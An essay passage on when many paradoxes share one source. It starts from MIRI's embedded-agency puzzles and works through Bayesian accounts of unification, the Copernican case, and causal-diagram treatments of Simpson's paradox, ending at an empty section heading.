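# When a cluster of paradoxes points to one missing insight

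## What does it mean for one insight to dissolve many paradoxes?

A paradox is an apparently sound argument that leads from apparently true premises to a conclusion that seems unacceptable. Paradoxes occur in logic, mathematics, physics, statistics and the theory of rational choice, often in groups. Sometimes researchers resolve a whole group at once by giving up one concept or assumption that every argument in it relied on. In other cases the paradoxes turn out to have little to do with one another, and researchers have to deal with them one at a time. Knowing in advance which to expect would help researchers decide where to spend years of work.

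A current example comes from the theory of agents, which are systems that form beliefs and make choices. The standard mathematical models place the agent outside its environment, roughly as a chess player sits outside the board. The player can hold the whole position in mind, and the pieces can't affect the player. An embedded agent, such as a person or a robot, is part of the world it reasons about and acts on. Because it is smaller than that world, it has no room for a complete model of it, and it has to reason about itself as one more physical object. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, collected the unsolved problems that arise for embedded agents in a series of essays called "Embedded Agency". In the closing essay, *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), MIRI wrote that embedded agency seems like "a central mystery underlying many concrete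 difficulties".

In online discussion of the essays, a commenter who follows the field but doesn't do research in it turned this remark into an argument for optimism. Our theories of reasoning, of decision-making and of how an agent models itself and its environment fail in many places, and embeddedness is a common theme in those failures. It may therefore be useful to study them together. They may also be more tractable than they look, because one deep enough insight into how embedded agents reason could resolve many of them at once.

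The commenter thinks that if a formal model of an agent breaks as soon as the agent reasons about itself, the model was wrong all along, and a better one would make other things clearer too. MIRI gave a similar diagnosis: "We sure do seem to be working with the wrong basic concepts today". However, *We are confused about agency* contains the objection that statistics, economics and game theory already share powerful concepts for describing agents. One can accept the advice to study the puzzles side by side without assuming much, but the conclusion about tractability is a far stronger claim and needs much more support than a common theme.

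### Paradoxes, anomalies, clusters and themes

In *The Ways of Paradox*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1976) defined a paradox much as above, as a conclusion that at first sounds absurd but has an argument to sustain it. In *What, exactly, is a paradox?*, Lycan (2010) proposed a definition that does not single out one statement as the conclusion. A paradox is instead a set of statements that are each very plausible but cannot all be true, and resolving it means deciding on principled grounds which one to give up. Lycan's reason is that a valid argument shows only that its premises are inconsistent with the denial of its conclusion, not which of these statements is false.

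In Lycan's form, Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise consists of four statements. Achilles, the faster runner, has to complete infinitely many stages before he draws level, because each time he reaches the spot where the tortoise was, the tortoise has moved on a little. Every stage takes some time. Infinitely many stretches of time add up to an endless time. Yet Achilles does catch the tortoise. At least one of these statements must be false.

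An anomaly is a result that an accepted theory does not predict and cannot readily explain. Mercury's orbit was an anomaly for Newton's theory of gravity because it turned slightly faster than the theory predicted. An anomaly is a conflict between a theory and an observation rather than among things people already believe, as in a paradox, but both raise the question of what to give up.

A cluster is a group of paradoxes or anomalies that people have come to treat as related. Scott Garrabrant, one of the two main writers of the MIRI series, explained in a comment under its opening essay, *Embedded Agents*, that the series mostly contains problems his team had already been working on. The team had earlier presented them as a list of things it wished it understood about aligning AI, that is, about making AI systems pursue what people intend. The series presented the same list as one central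 mystery with many parts. Grouping the problems later is no objection to the grouping, but it does mean that the cluster exists partly because of how researchers chose to present their work.

A shared theme is a feature that every member of a cluster has, whether or not it causes the paradoxes. Self-reference is a shared theme of many logical paradoxes, and embeddedness is the proposed theme of the puzzles about agents.

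### Solving a paradox and dissolving it

Some paradoxes can be solved without new ideas. Quine gives an easy example from the mathematician Augustus De Morgan. Let x = 1. Then x² = x, so x² − 1 = x − 1. Dividing both sides by x − 1 gives x + 1 = 1, and since x = 1, 2 = 1. The mistake is dividing by x − 1, which is zero. The rules of arithmetic already forbid that step, so spotting the mistake solves the paradox without changing any concepts.

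Zeno's Achilles was harder. Give the tortoise a lead of 90 metres, and let Achilles run at 10 metres a second and the tortoise at 1. Achilles needs 9 seconds to reach the tortoise's starting point, 0.9 seconds for the next stage, then 0.09, and so on without end. After n stages the time on the clock is

10 × (1 − 1/10ⁿ) seconds.

This number never passes 10, but it gets as close to 10 as we like if n is large enough. Mathematicians now define the sum of an infinite series as the value that such running totals approach, if there is one. By that definition, the infinitely many stages take exactly 10 seconds, and Achilles draws level at the 100-metre mark. So the statement to give up is that infinitely many stretches of time always add up to an endless time.

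It would be a little unfair to say that Zeno merely made a slip. In Zeno's day nobody had the concept of a convergent series, as Quine pointed out, and the belief that endless additions give an endless total was simply part of how people thought. To dissolve a paradox is to replace the concept or assumption that generated it, so that the question no longer arises in its old form. Someone who has the modern definition has no reason to ask how Achilles gets to the end of an infinite time, since there is no infinite time to get through. (Philosophers still argue about whether this disposes of everything that troubled Zeno. It does dispose of the argument as Quine reconstructed it.)

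Quine sorts paradoxes into three classes. A veridical paradox has a true conclusion that only sounds absurd. Frederic, in *The Pirates of Penzance*, has reached 21 after five birthdays, which is possible for someone born on 29 February. A falsidical paradox has a false conclusion and a detectable fallacy, as in the proof that 2 = 1. An antinomy produces a contradiction by accepted ways of reasoning, and people can accommodate it only by "a repudiation of part of our conceptual heritage". Antinomies are therefore the paradoxes that need dissolving. Once people are used to the new concept, the old antinomy can look like a falsidical paradox, and Quine thinks this happened to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise.

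Lycan objected that such a classification depends heavily on what people happen to know and how well they reason. In his view, the difference between a manageable paradox and an antinomy is one of degree, and depends on how plausible the statements are overall and how much less plausible the suspect statement is than the rest. This seems right, and it means that the line between solving and dissolving is blurred too. The line is still worth drawing, because a new concept can apply to paradoxes that nobody had in mind when introducing it. For example, the definition of an infinite sum also answers Zeno's Dichotomy, in which a runner must cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on forever. By contrast, spotting De Morgan's division by zero doesn't help with paradoxes that have no such division.

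### One change or many repairs

A single insight here means one change of concepts that dissolves most of the paradoxes in a cluster without a separate repair for each. Quine's discussion of truth illustrates the difference between such a change and separate repairs, using an antinomy that Kurt Grelling devised in 1908. Call an adjective "heterological" if it is not true of itself. "Long" is heterological, since it is not a long word. But if "heterological" is heterological, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is.

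The simplest response is to forbid the words "true of" in this one case, but that blocks only Grelling's antinomy. The sentence "This sentence is false" would need its own ban, and so would a puzzle that Bertrand Russell credited to the librarian G. G. Berry. In that puzzle, the phrase "the least number not specifiable in less than nineteen syllables" specifies that number in eighteen. This approach produces a growing list of bans, with no particular reason to think the list is complete.

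Drawing on work by Russell and Alfred Tarski, Quine described a rule that covers all three. The rule attaches a number to every use of "true", "true of" and related words, and lets such a word apply only to expressions in which all the truth words have lower numbers. The troublesome sentences then become either meaningless or harmlessly false. Berry's puzzle falls under the rule because "specifiable" and "true of" can be defined in terms of each other. Nobody speaks this way, and Quine admitted that the device is artificial, but he guessed that our descendants might find it as natural as we find convergent series. It is hard to say whether the rule is an insight or only a tidy repair while it still feels imposed.

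Numbering the truth words does not resolve Russell's own antinomy, which concerns the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. That class is a member of itself if and only if it is not. The antinomy looks just like Grelling's, but its crucial words are "class" and "member", which nobody can define in terms of truth. Quine concluded that the two antinomies belong to different families. Not all philosophers agree, but if he is right, two paradoxes can share a striking theme and still have different sources.

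### Three claims inside one argument

The optimistic argument about embedded agents contains three claims, and they need separate evidence.

- **Common source:** the puzzles have one source. In Lycan's terms, if someone wrote out each puzzle as a set of clashing statements, the same faulty assumption would appear in all or most of the sets.
- **Single insight:** one insight about that source would settle most of the puzzles.
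- **Findability:** people can find that insight with realistic effort.

Problems can share a theme without having a common source. Suppose the landowners of a village are quarrelling over a dozen boundaries, all of them along the river. The river is the shared theme, but it may have nothing to do with the quarrels. One may have started with a forged deed and another with a hedge that somebody moved at night.

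Now suppose instead that all twelve quarrels arose because one surveyor's measuring chain was the wrong length. If the chain was always two per cent too long, one correction to the deeds settles them all. But if it stretched a little every year and the surveyor never dated the measurements, somebody has to work out each plot separately, so the quarrels share a source but no single insight resolves them. Even when one correction would be enough, it may be impossible to find, for example if the chain has rusted away and every marker from which someone could recover its length is gone.

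Each claim builds on the one before, so the probability of the whole argument is the product of three probabilities: that the paradoxes have a common source, that a single insight is enough if they do, and that people can find that insight if it exists. Someone who puts each of these at 70 per cent, which is fairly generous, should put the whole argument at about 34 per cent.

A shared theme supports the claim of findability least, and MIRI's researchers were not especially optimistic about it. They thought the research community was unlikely to work most of this out just by building more capable systems, and noted that evolution had produced human brains by brute-force search, without understanding any of it. Garrabrant, in the comment under *Embedded Agents*, described the research as the start of a long journey on which people accumulate understanding until the problem looks easier. That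 journey could end in one decisive insight, but it is not how one would describe a problem that is about to turn out surprisingly easy.

### Weighing evidence with odds

How much should a shared theme raise anyone's confidence in a common source? Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the form of the answer. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare two rival hypotheses:

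posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are how many times more probable one hypothesis is than its rival before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

Suppose the hall lamp does not come on. Either its bulb has burned out or a fuse has blown, and in this house burned-out bulbs are nine times as common as blown fuses, so the prior odds of a blown fuse are 1 to 9. You try the kitchen lamp, which is on the same circuit, and it does not come on either. If the fuse has blown, this was practically certain. If only the hall bulb has burned out, the kitchen lamp must have failed by coincidence, for which 1 chance in 100 seems about right. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100, and the posterior odds of a blown fuse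 are 100 to 9, or about 11 to 1, which is a probability of roughly 92 per cent.

Suppose instead that the kitchen bulb burned out last week, and you remember that nobody replaced it. Both lamps are still dark, but the kitchen lamp would have been dark under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9.

Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, but its likelihood ratio has to allow for what the earlier evidence has already made probable. For example, you learn little from a third dead lamp if it hangs from the same broken fitting as the second.

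The puzzles about agents may have one source or several unrelated ones. The evidence is that they all involve embeddedness, and the likelihood ratio depends on how probable it was that puzzles with unrelated sources would share that theme anyway. The best guide to the prior odds is how often clusters of paradoxes in other fields have turned out to have a single source.

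## When one hypothesis explains many things, how much does that support it?

Nobody yet has the insight that might dissolve the puzzles about agents, so it is easier to start with cases where someone has already proposed a unifying hypothesis and ask how much its unifying power adds to the evidence for it. Philosophers of science disagree about this, though less than they first appear to.

### Consilience and common origins

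A hypothesis devised to explain one class of facts sometimes explains a quite different class as well. The Victorian scholar William Whewell called this a consilience of inductions, and his best-known example was gravity. Newton's law that the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance explained Kepler's third law, which relates the planets' periods to their distances from the Sun. It also explained Kepler's other two laws, about the shape of the orbits and the planets' changing speed, which nobody had been able to connect with the third. Whewell wrote that "no accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence", a remark quoted in the philosopher Wayne Myrvold's *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003). But consilience does not make a theory certain, although Whewell thought it did. Newton's theory could not explain the orbit of Mercury.

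In 2002 the historian of science Michel Janssen described a similar pattern, the common-origin inference, in which people infer from striking coincidences a single source that would explain them all. Norton (2025) gives an everyday example in *Common Origin Inferences and the Material Theory of Induction*. When the lights go out across a city all at once, we infer a power failure rather than a coincidence in which everyone turned off their own lights.

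Janssen found this pattern in the work of Copernicus, Darwin and Einstein, and counted the best cases among the strongest evidence science has produced. Duerr and Wolf (2025), in *Cosmic Conundrums, Common Origins, and Omnivorous Constraints*, object that we can't learn how often such inferences fail from a list of successes. They conclude that a common-origin inference shows that a hypothesis is worth pursuing, not that it is probably true. Norton reports that Janssen has since moved toward this view.

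### What the Earth's motion explained

Planets usually drift eastward against the stars, but from time to time each one stops, moves backwards for a while, then resumes its course. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy explained this by placing each planet on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre travels along a larger circle around the Earth. We see the planet reverse when it moves backwards on the epicycle faster than the epicycle's centre moves forwards.

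This scheme can match the sky well, but each planet's small circle is independent of the others. Nothing in the basic design prevents Mars from reversing three times as often as it does, or from reversing when it stands next to the Sun. To get the right results, Ptolemy had to tie each planet to the Sun separately:

- Mars, Jupiter and Saturn reverse only when they are opposite the Sun in the sky. For each of them, the line from the centre of the small circle to the planet has to stay parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun.
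- Mercury and Venus never stray far from the Sun. For both, the centre of the small circle has to stay on the line from the Earth to the Sun.

Astronomers noticed how odd this was. In the fifteenth century, Georg Peurbach, who believed the Earth was at the center of the universe, called the Sun "the common mirror and measure" for the planets' motions.

In the system Copernicus published in 1543, the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Mars seems to move backwards when the Earth, on its faster inner orbit, overtakes it. At that moment the Earth is between Mars and the Sun, so Mars is opposite the Sun in our sky. Jupiter and Saturn seem to reverse for the same reason. Mercury and Venus always appear close to the Sun because their orbits lie inside ours.

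The timing of the reversals follows too. Mars takes 1.88 years to go round, so it covers about 0.53 of a lap each year. The Earth covers a whole lap, gaining 0.47 of a lap on Mars each year and overtaking it every 2.14 years, which matches the observed interval between reversals. The same arithmetic gives an interval of 1.09 years for Jupiter, which takes about 12 years to go round, and 1.03 years for Saturn, which takes about 30. In Ptolemy's basic scheme, the time Mars takes to go round does not determine how often it reverses.

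People often describe this advantage as simplicity. The historian Thomas Kuhn replied that the complete systems of Copernicus and Ptolemy each used more than thirty circles and predicted about equally well, so choosing between them was at first a matter of taste. Myrvold thinks this conclusion is premature. In his view, the Copernican system makes one set of facts about the planets informative about another, which is a matter of evidence rather than taste, regardless of the number of circles.

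Still, the evidence supports a little less than Copernicus claimed. Later in the sixteenth century, Tycho Brahe proposed that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. The relative motions are the same in both systems, so Tycho's explains the regularities just as well. The regularities show that the planets' orbits centre on the Sun, but astronomers needed other evidence to show that the Earth moves.

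### Myrvold's measure of unification

Myrvold starts with a measure of how much two statements, p and q, reveal about each other:

I(p, q) = log₂ [ P(p and q) / (P(p) × P(q)) ].

If p and q are independent, the fraction equals 1 and its logarithm is 0. If learning one makes the other more probable, the logarithm is positive. I(p, q) is measured in bits, and each bit represents a doubling of probability, so if learning p makes q eight times as probable, I(p, q) is 3.

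A hypothesis h unifies two pieces of evidence, e₁ and e₂, to the extent that they reveal more about each other if h is true than they do otherwise:

U = I(e₁, e₂ given h) − I(e₁, e₂).

When U is positive, we have what Myrvold later named mutual information unification. Now let the support that evidence gives to h be the logarithm of the factor by which it raises h's probability. It then follows from Bayes's rule that

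support from e₁ and e₂ together = support from e₁ + support from e₂ + U.

The proof uses Bayes's rule, by which the support that any evidence e gives h is log₂ [P(e given h) / P(e)]. Subtracting the separate supports from e₁ and e₂ from their joint support leaves exactly U. The result extends to any number of pieces of evidence and holds whatever the prior probabilities are. We don't have to assume in advance that nature is simple, because unification already counts as part of the ordinary evidence.

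When two hypotheses compete, the same result fits the odds form of Bayes's rule. The likelihood ratio for the joint evidence is the product of the ratio for e₁, the ratio for e₂, and a factor for how much better one hypothesis unifies e₁ and e₂ than the other does.

Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, illustrates this with coins. Suppose you receive two records of ten coin flips, and both read HHHTTHTHHT. Either someone flipped one fair coin ten times and reported the results twice, or someone flipped two fair coins ten times each. Each record has a probability of 1/1,024 under both hypotheses, so neither record on its own favours one coin over two. But the probability of getting both records is 1/1,024 with one coin, because the second record repeats the first, and 1/1,024 × 1/1,024 with two. Together, the records therefore favour one coin by a likelihood ratio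 of 1,024, all of which comes from unification. Someone who began by thinking two coins a hundred times as probable as one should now favour one coin by about 10 to 1.

Astronomers met a real case of this kind in 1979, as Blanchard (2018) recounts in *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification*. They found two images of quasars, which are extremely bright and distant objects, with exactly matching spectra. If there were two quasars, the match would be an extraordinary coincidence. If there was only one, and the gravity of something massive in between had bent its light into two images, the match was practically guaranteed. Later observations revealed a cluster of galaxies in the right place. (The physicist Jean Perrin's argument for atoms, from thirteen agreeing measurements of Avogadro's number, has the same form.)

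In the Copernican scheme, the period of Mars determines the interval between its reversals of direction in the sky, and vice versa. In Ptolemy's basic scheme the two numbers are independent, so together they support Copernicus far more strongly than Ptolemy. The other planets add further support.

But the comparison has to be between outlines of the two systems that leave some numbers open. Once an astronomer has filled in every number, either system entails all the observations, so one observation gives no further information about another. This agrees with Whewell, who was impressed when a hypothesis adjusted to fit one class of facts also fit another class without further adjustment.

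Strong support for a hypothesis need not produce belief if the hypothesis had a very low prior probability. Ptolemy thought that a turning Earth would leave clouds and thrown objects behind, so he had a reason to assign a moving Earth a very low prior. In Myrvold's view, a person who accepted that physics could reasonably go on doubting that the Earth moved, but should have admitted that the planets counted in favour of Copernicus. The doubts lasted well into the seventeenth century. Norton notes that in 1651 the astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli listed 49 arguments for the Earth's motion and 77 against it, and that Robert Hooke was still writing about the Copernican "hypothesis" in 1674.

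### Does a common origin deserve extra credit?

If both records come from a single coin, each is informative about the other, and they have a common origin. To find out which of these matters, Myrvold adds a third hypothesis, that there were two fair coins whose results happened to match. This "lucky match" involves no common origin, but anyone who accepts it can still infer one record from the other. The two records therefore raise the probability of the lucky match and of the single coin by the same factor, which is 1,024 times the factor for two coins in general.

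However, the lucky match started out 1,024 times less probable than two coins in general, which cancels what it gains by fitting the evidence. We are right to prefer the single coin, but only because a lucky match was so improbable from the start. Ptolemy's finished system, with all its ties to the Sun, is in the same position as the lucky match. It fits the evidence as well as the Copernican system does, but nobody would have expected those ties to hold before seeing the evidence.

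Under Bayes's rule, a hypothesis therefore gets no extra support for tracing the evidence to a common origin. Myrvold makes this point with a joke in a footnote to his earlier paper. A preacher urges a Bayesian called Peter to raise his confidence in hypotheses that unify the evidence. When Peter asks whether he should raise it more than he would anyway, the preacher says he should raise it by exactly the same amount.

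The philosopher Marc Lange objected in 2004 that scientists don't judge hypotheses this way. Einstein connected several puzzling facts about light by proposing that it comes in separate packets. A rival hypothesis is that light does not come in packets but, by sheer coincidence, always behaves as if it did. This rival makes the same facts informative about one another, yet Lange held that the facts support Einstein's hypothesis more. Myrvold replies that we have to distinguish how probable a hypothesis is after the evidence from how much the evidence raised its probability. Einstein's hypothesis is far more probable after the evidence, but it was also far more probable before. I find this reply convincing, because simple talk of "support" seems to me ambiguous in just this way.

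Another of Lange's examples is harder to dismiss. In Blanchard's version, a patient has pleuritis, an inflammation around the lungs, and a rash across the cheeks. Lupus can cause both. The patient could instead have two unrelated diseases, with flu causing the pleuritis and Bloom's syndrome causing the rash. Whichever diagnosis we assume, learning about the rash doesn't change how likely the pleuritis is. So neither diagnosis unifies the symptoms in Myrvold's sense, but lupus still looks like the better explanation.

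Myrvold thinks the answer depends on how common the diseases are. Suppose lupus and the two other diseases each affect one patient in 100, occur independently, and cause their symptoms equally reliably. Then only one patient in 10,000 has both of the other diseases, so lupus is 100 times as probable as the pair. If instead lupus affects one patient in 100,000 and each of the others affects one in 50, the pair occurs in one patient in 2,500 and is 40 times as probable as lupus. In that case, a doctor who preferred lupus merely because it is a single cause would be wrong.

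Blanchard agrees with the arithmetic but finds a general pattern in it. The prior probability of a hypothesis is the product of the prior probabilities of its explanations for each symptom, times a factor for how strongly those explanations support one another, which he calls explanatory coherence. Flu and Bloom's syndrome are unrelated, so the factor is 1 and the prior is 1/100 × 1/100. Lupus explains both symptoms by the same fact, so the factor is 100 and the prior is 1/100. An assumption that explains both symptoms lowers the prior only once. Blanchard argues that this preference for unified explanations follows from the probability calculus, so nobody has to add it as a separate rule.

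Blanchard admits that his account doesn't support Lange's claim about light, because a hypothesis that explains two facts by the same sheer coincidence is also made less probable by that coincidence only once. He advises those who value explanation to give up the claim, since sheer coincidences are usually so improbable that we will reject them anyway.

Blanchard's result gives us a limited reason to take seriously a common source for a cluster of paradoxes. It assumes that the shared fault is about as plausible an explanation of each paradox as the best separate fault. It also compares lupus with one particular pair of diseases, whereas "unrelated causes" covers every possible pair. There may be hundreds of ways for several paradoxes to have unrelated faults, and even if each is improbable, the probability that one of them is correct may be quite high.

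### When finding a unified theory is surprising

Myrvold considers only evidence about the things the theory describes, such as the positions of planets. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid (2025) argue in *Unification and Surprise* that the fact that anyone managed to find a unified theory can be evidence too.

They imagine scientists who have data from two very different areas and do not expect any one theory to cover both. Then someone finds such a theory. The best explanation of why the data allow it may be that the correct theory really is unified. If a serious search turns up no other unified theory, this also raises the probability of the one that the scientists have. (By "correct" they mean only that a theory agrees with all the data that people could collect in the area.)

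The strength of this evidence depends on how probable it is that some unified theory would fit the available data even if the correct theory were not unified. If that was certain, finding one is no evidence that the correct theory is unified. If the probability was only one in ten, finding one gives a likelihood ratio of 10.

Castellani and colleagues give a toy calculation with one unified theory and nine that are not unified. Scientists think the unified theory is twice as likely to be correct as any single one of the others, so its probability is 2/11, or about 0.18. If finding the theory is no surprise, its probability stays at 0.18. If a unified theory had only a one in ten chance of fitting even if it were wrong, finding it raises the odds from 2:9 to 20:9, a probability of 0.69. Castellani and colleagues arrive at 0.66 because they also allow for a second unified theory that nobody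 has found yet.

Those numbers are invented, but particle physicists can calculate how surprising a fit is. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow found that the known particles fit the pattern of a larger symmetry, which would unite three of the fundamental forces. Only about 3.2 per cent of otherwise plausible sets of particles would fit such a pattern. A physicist who had given this kind of unification a 3 per cent chance should therefore raise it to about 49 per cent. The starting figure is still a matter of judgement, and a physicist who began at 0.3 per cent would reach only about 9 per cent.

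Conspiracy theories show why it matters how surprising a hypothesis's fit is. They trace many seemingly unrelated events to one hidden group, and believers are impressed by how well everything fits. But a conspiracy theorist can always add another secret agent or forged document, so some such theory was practically certain to fit the events, whether or not there was a conspiracy. Castellani and colleagues conclude that the fit adds no support. Believers find the fit surprising because they underestimate how easy such theories are to build.

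The same thing can happen in respectable research. Some scholars linked the spread of the Indo-European languages to the spread of farming from Anatolia, and others linked it to the rise of horse riding on the Eurasian steppe. Each story connected two major prehistoric changes and won many supporters. Recent genetic evidence has made both more doubtful. Castellani and colleagues think people should have been wary from the start, because the data were loose enough that a careful scholar could expect to find some unified story. It also seems to me a warning sign that two rival stories both fitted the data.

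This account is consistent with Bayes's rule. It requires a number that people can rarely calculate, but even a rough estimate can be useful. The claim that all philosophical paradoxes come from misusing language is so flexible that it would fit almost any paradox, so its wide fit is weak evidence for it. If a precise diagnosis could easily have failed on the second paradox but fits it, that fit is much stronger evidence.

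### Facts about the particular case

Norton doubts that any general rule, with or without probabilities, can tell good common-origin inferences from bad ones. In his "material theory of induction", the justification for an inference is always some fact about its particular domain. When a city goes dark, we infer a power failure because of what we know about electricity grids and people's habits. If we also knew that the residents had planned to switch off their lights at that moment as a protest, an inference of the same form would be bad. Norton traces several famous failures to false or missing background assumptions.

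One of his successful cases is Einstein's theory of special relativity. Motion affects measurements of length and time in the same way whatever the instruments are made of. Einstein traced this to space and time themselves, which is a good inference because such measurements reflect the real lengths and times. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz accepted the same measurements, but held that only those made at rest in the ether, an invisible medium, gave the true values. By his own theory, no experiment could determine which state of motion was rest in the ether, so he relied on an assumption that no evidence could support.

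Copernicus was in a weaker position than Einstein. According to Norton, the justification for Copernicus's inference relied on the very hypothesis he was inferring, that the planets, including the Earth, go round the Sun, and in 1543 that was only provisional. His supporters had to find independent evidence. Galileo's telescope provided some by showing that Venus has phases like the Moon's and that Jupiter has moons. Norton presumes that only Newton's physics, in 1687, settled the matter.

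Norton calls the Bayesian treatment "a smokescreen of superfluous mathematical formulae". He argues that if the probabilities are only someone's opinions, they express prejudice and prove nothing, and that if evidence has shaped them, we would do better to look at that evidence directly. This is a fair complaint about the 2/11 in the toy calculation, which rests entirely on stipulation. It is less fair to the coin example, where the factor of 1,024 comes from the facts that the coins are fair and that separate coins do not influence each other. The formula is also useful there because few people would guess the size of the factor without it.

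Norton's practical advice is sound even for those who keep using the formulae. When the evidence for a common origin is weak, he recommends learning more about the domain instead of refining the rules of inference. For a cluster of paradoxes, that means checking which assumptions each argument actually uses.

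## Did causal diagrams dissolve the paradoxes of statistics?

One set of ideas now handles several famous paradoxes in statistics. Since the 1980s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have developed diagrams of what causes what, along with rules for using them. Pearl thinks the paradoxes mostly come from the single mistake of reading a statement about frequencies as a statement about effects. The arguments behind the paradoxes are precise enough to check where each one goes wrong, so they are a good test of how much of a cluster one insight can resolve.

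### Seeing and doing

On days when many people carry umbrellas, it rains more often. Seeing umbrellas is therefore evidence of rain, but handing out umbrellas would not make it rain. Pearl writes P(rain | umbrellas) for the probability of rain given that we see umbrellas, and P(rain | do(umbrellas)) for the probability of rain if someone hands them out whatever the weather. A table of past frequencies gives the first number. It gives the second only if we also know something about causes. (The same distinction matters in causal decision theory and Newcomb's problem, which belong with the puzzles about agency.)

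A causal diagram supplies that knowledge. It has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects, and the arrows never form a loop. If we want to know the effect of x on y, a third variable z can play any of three roles:

- A **confounder** is a common cause, x ← z → y. Age is a confounder if older people are more likely to take a drug and also more likely to die.
- A **mediator** lies on the way from cause to effect, x → z → y. A drug may prevent strokes by lowering blood pressure.
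- A **collider** is a common effect, x → z ← y. A flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting.

A confounder z makes x and y go together even if neither affects the other, and the association disappears when we compare only cases with the same z. If z is a collider, holding it fixed can create an association between x and y. For example, flat batteries and empty tanks are generally unrelated, but if a car won't start and its tank is full, a flat battery becomes much more likely.

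Data alone can't always show whether z is a common cause of x and y or a step between them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) points out, both x ← z → y and x → z → y lead us to expect that x and y will be associated overall but independent once z is fixed.

### Simpson's paradox

In 1986 Charig and colleagues compared treatments for kidney stones. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B removed the stones through a small puncture. The success rates were:

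| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B on small stones and on large ones, but worse overall. Lycan's form of the paradox has four statements: A is better for patients with small stones; A is better for patients with large stones; a treatment that is better for both groups is better for patients as a whole; yet B is better for patients as a whole.

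The last statement is the one to give up. Large stones are harder to treat, and three-quarters of the patients who had treatment A had large stones, compared with less than a quarter of those who had B. So the bottom row of the table compares mostly hard cases with mostly easy ones. It correctly shows that patients who had B were more likely to recover, but not that B was the reason.

If stone size is the only confounder, the adjustment formula gives the effect of each treatment:

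P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z).

Here x is the treatment, y is success, and the sum runs over the values of z, which are small and large. The formula takes the success rate in each group and weights it by that group's share of all the patients. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones, which is 51 per cent, and 49 per cent had large ones. So if everyone had received the same treatment, the expected success rates would be

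- A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.83
- B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.78.

The adjustment happens to swap the two overall figures almost exactly. The raw rates use the same sum with P(z | x) in place of P(z), so each treatment's rate is weighted by its own mix of patients.

Pearl's "back-door criterion", published in 1993, gives conditions under which this formula is correct. z must not be an effect of x, and holding z fixed must block every path between x and y that begins with an arrow into x, because any association those paths carry is not an effect of x. If surgeons had also sent the frailest patients to one of the treatments, holding stone size fixed would not block every such path, and 83 and 78 per cent would be wrong too.

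### The same numbers with a different story

The same numbers could come from a trial in which A and B are drugs and a coin toss decides which one each patient takes. Here z is the size of the stone when it is first measured, after a month, and y is whether the patient is free of stones after a year. Of the 350 patients on drug B, 270 have a small stone after a month, compared with 87 on drug A.

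In this story B works partly by shrinking stones. Stone size is a mediator, and the combined table gives the total effect of each drug, so a patient should choose B, with its 83 per cent success rate. Comparing only patients whose stones were the same size after a month would leave out much of B's benefit. Christensen (2014), in *Comment*, notes that the statistician David Cox had already warned in 1958 against adjusting an experiment for variables that the treatment affects.

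Sometimes people do want to exclude the part of an effect that passes through a mediator. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44 per cent of the men who applied for graduate study and about 35 per cent of the women, but most departments showed no significant bias against women. An applicant's sex may influence the choice of department, and some departments are harder to get into. The university-wide figures give the total effect of sex on admission. To find out whether admissions committees discriminated, we need the direct effect, which means comparing men and women who applied to the same department. Researchers have to decide which effect they want to estimate, because the diagram doesn't determine that.

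Checking whether z came before the treatment is not enough either. Suppose one hidden cause affects both x and z, and another affects both z and y. Then z is a collider even if someone measured it years before the treatment, and adjusting for it introduces an error. Pearl built a diagram with five extra variables in which the association can reverse each time the analyst adjusts for one more.

### Why the reversal seems impossible

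In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) set three tests for resolving the paradox. A solution has to explain why people are surprised, identify the situations in which a reversal can happen, and show which table gives the right answer in each. Causal diagrams meet the second test, and the back-door criterion helps with the third. To explain the surprise, Pearl relies on a "sure-thing" principle about causes. If an action makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup and does not change the sizes of the subgroups, it makes the outcome more likely in the whole population.

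This follows from the adjustment formula. Stone size before treatment doesn't depend on the treatment, so both treatments get the same weights P(z). If A has the higher rate in each stone-size group, it must also have the higher weighted average. People are right that a treatment can't help both groups while harming patients as a whole, but they mistakenly read the bottom row of the table as showing the treatments' effects.

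Bandyopadhyay, Greenwood and colleagues question this account of the surprise in *Simpson’s Paradox and Causality*, arguing that causes matter only for deciding what to do about a reversal. They imagine two bags of marbles. In each bag, a higher proportion of the big marbles than of the small ones are red. If we pour both bags into one box, the small marbles may have the higher proportion of red, which is surprising even though nobody is asking about causes. In their survey, only 12 per cent of students saw that the proportions in the parts do not determine the proportions in the whole.

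Those students may simply have been bad at fractions. The Stanford entry replies that the survey confirms that people make the mistake but does not identify the reasoning behind it. Even so, the marble example suggests that causal confusion is not the only source of the surprise. The entry treats this as a question for psychologists. Pearl's advice about which table to use does not depend on the answer.

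### Paradoxes of selection

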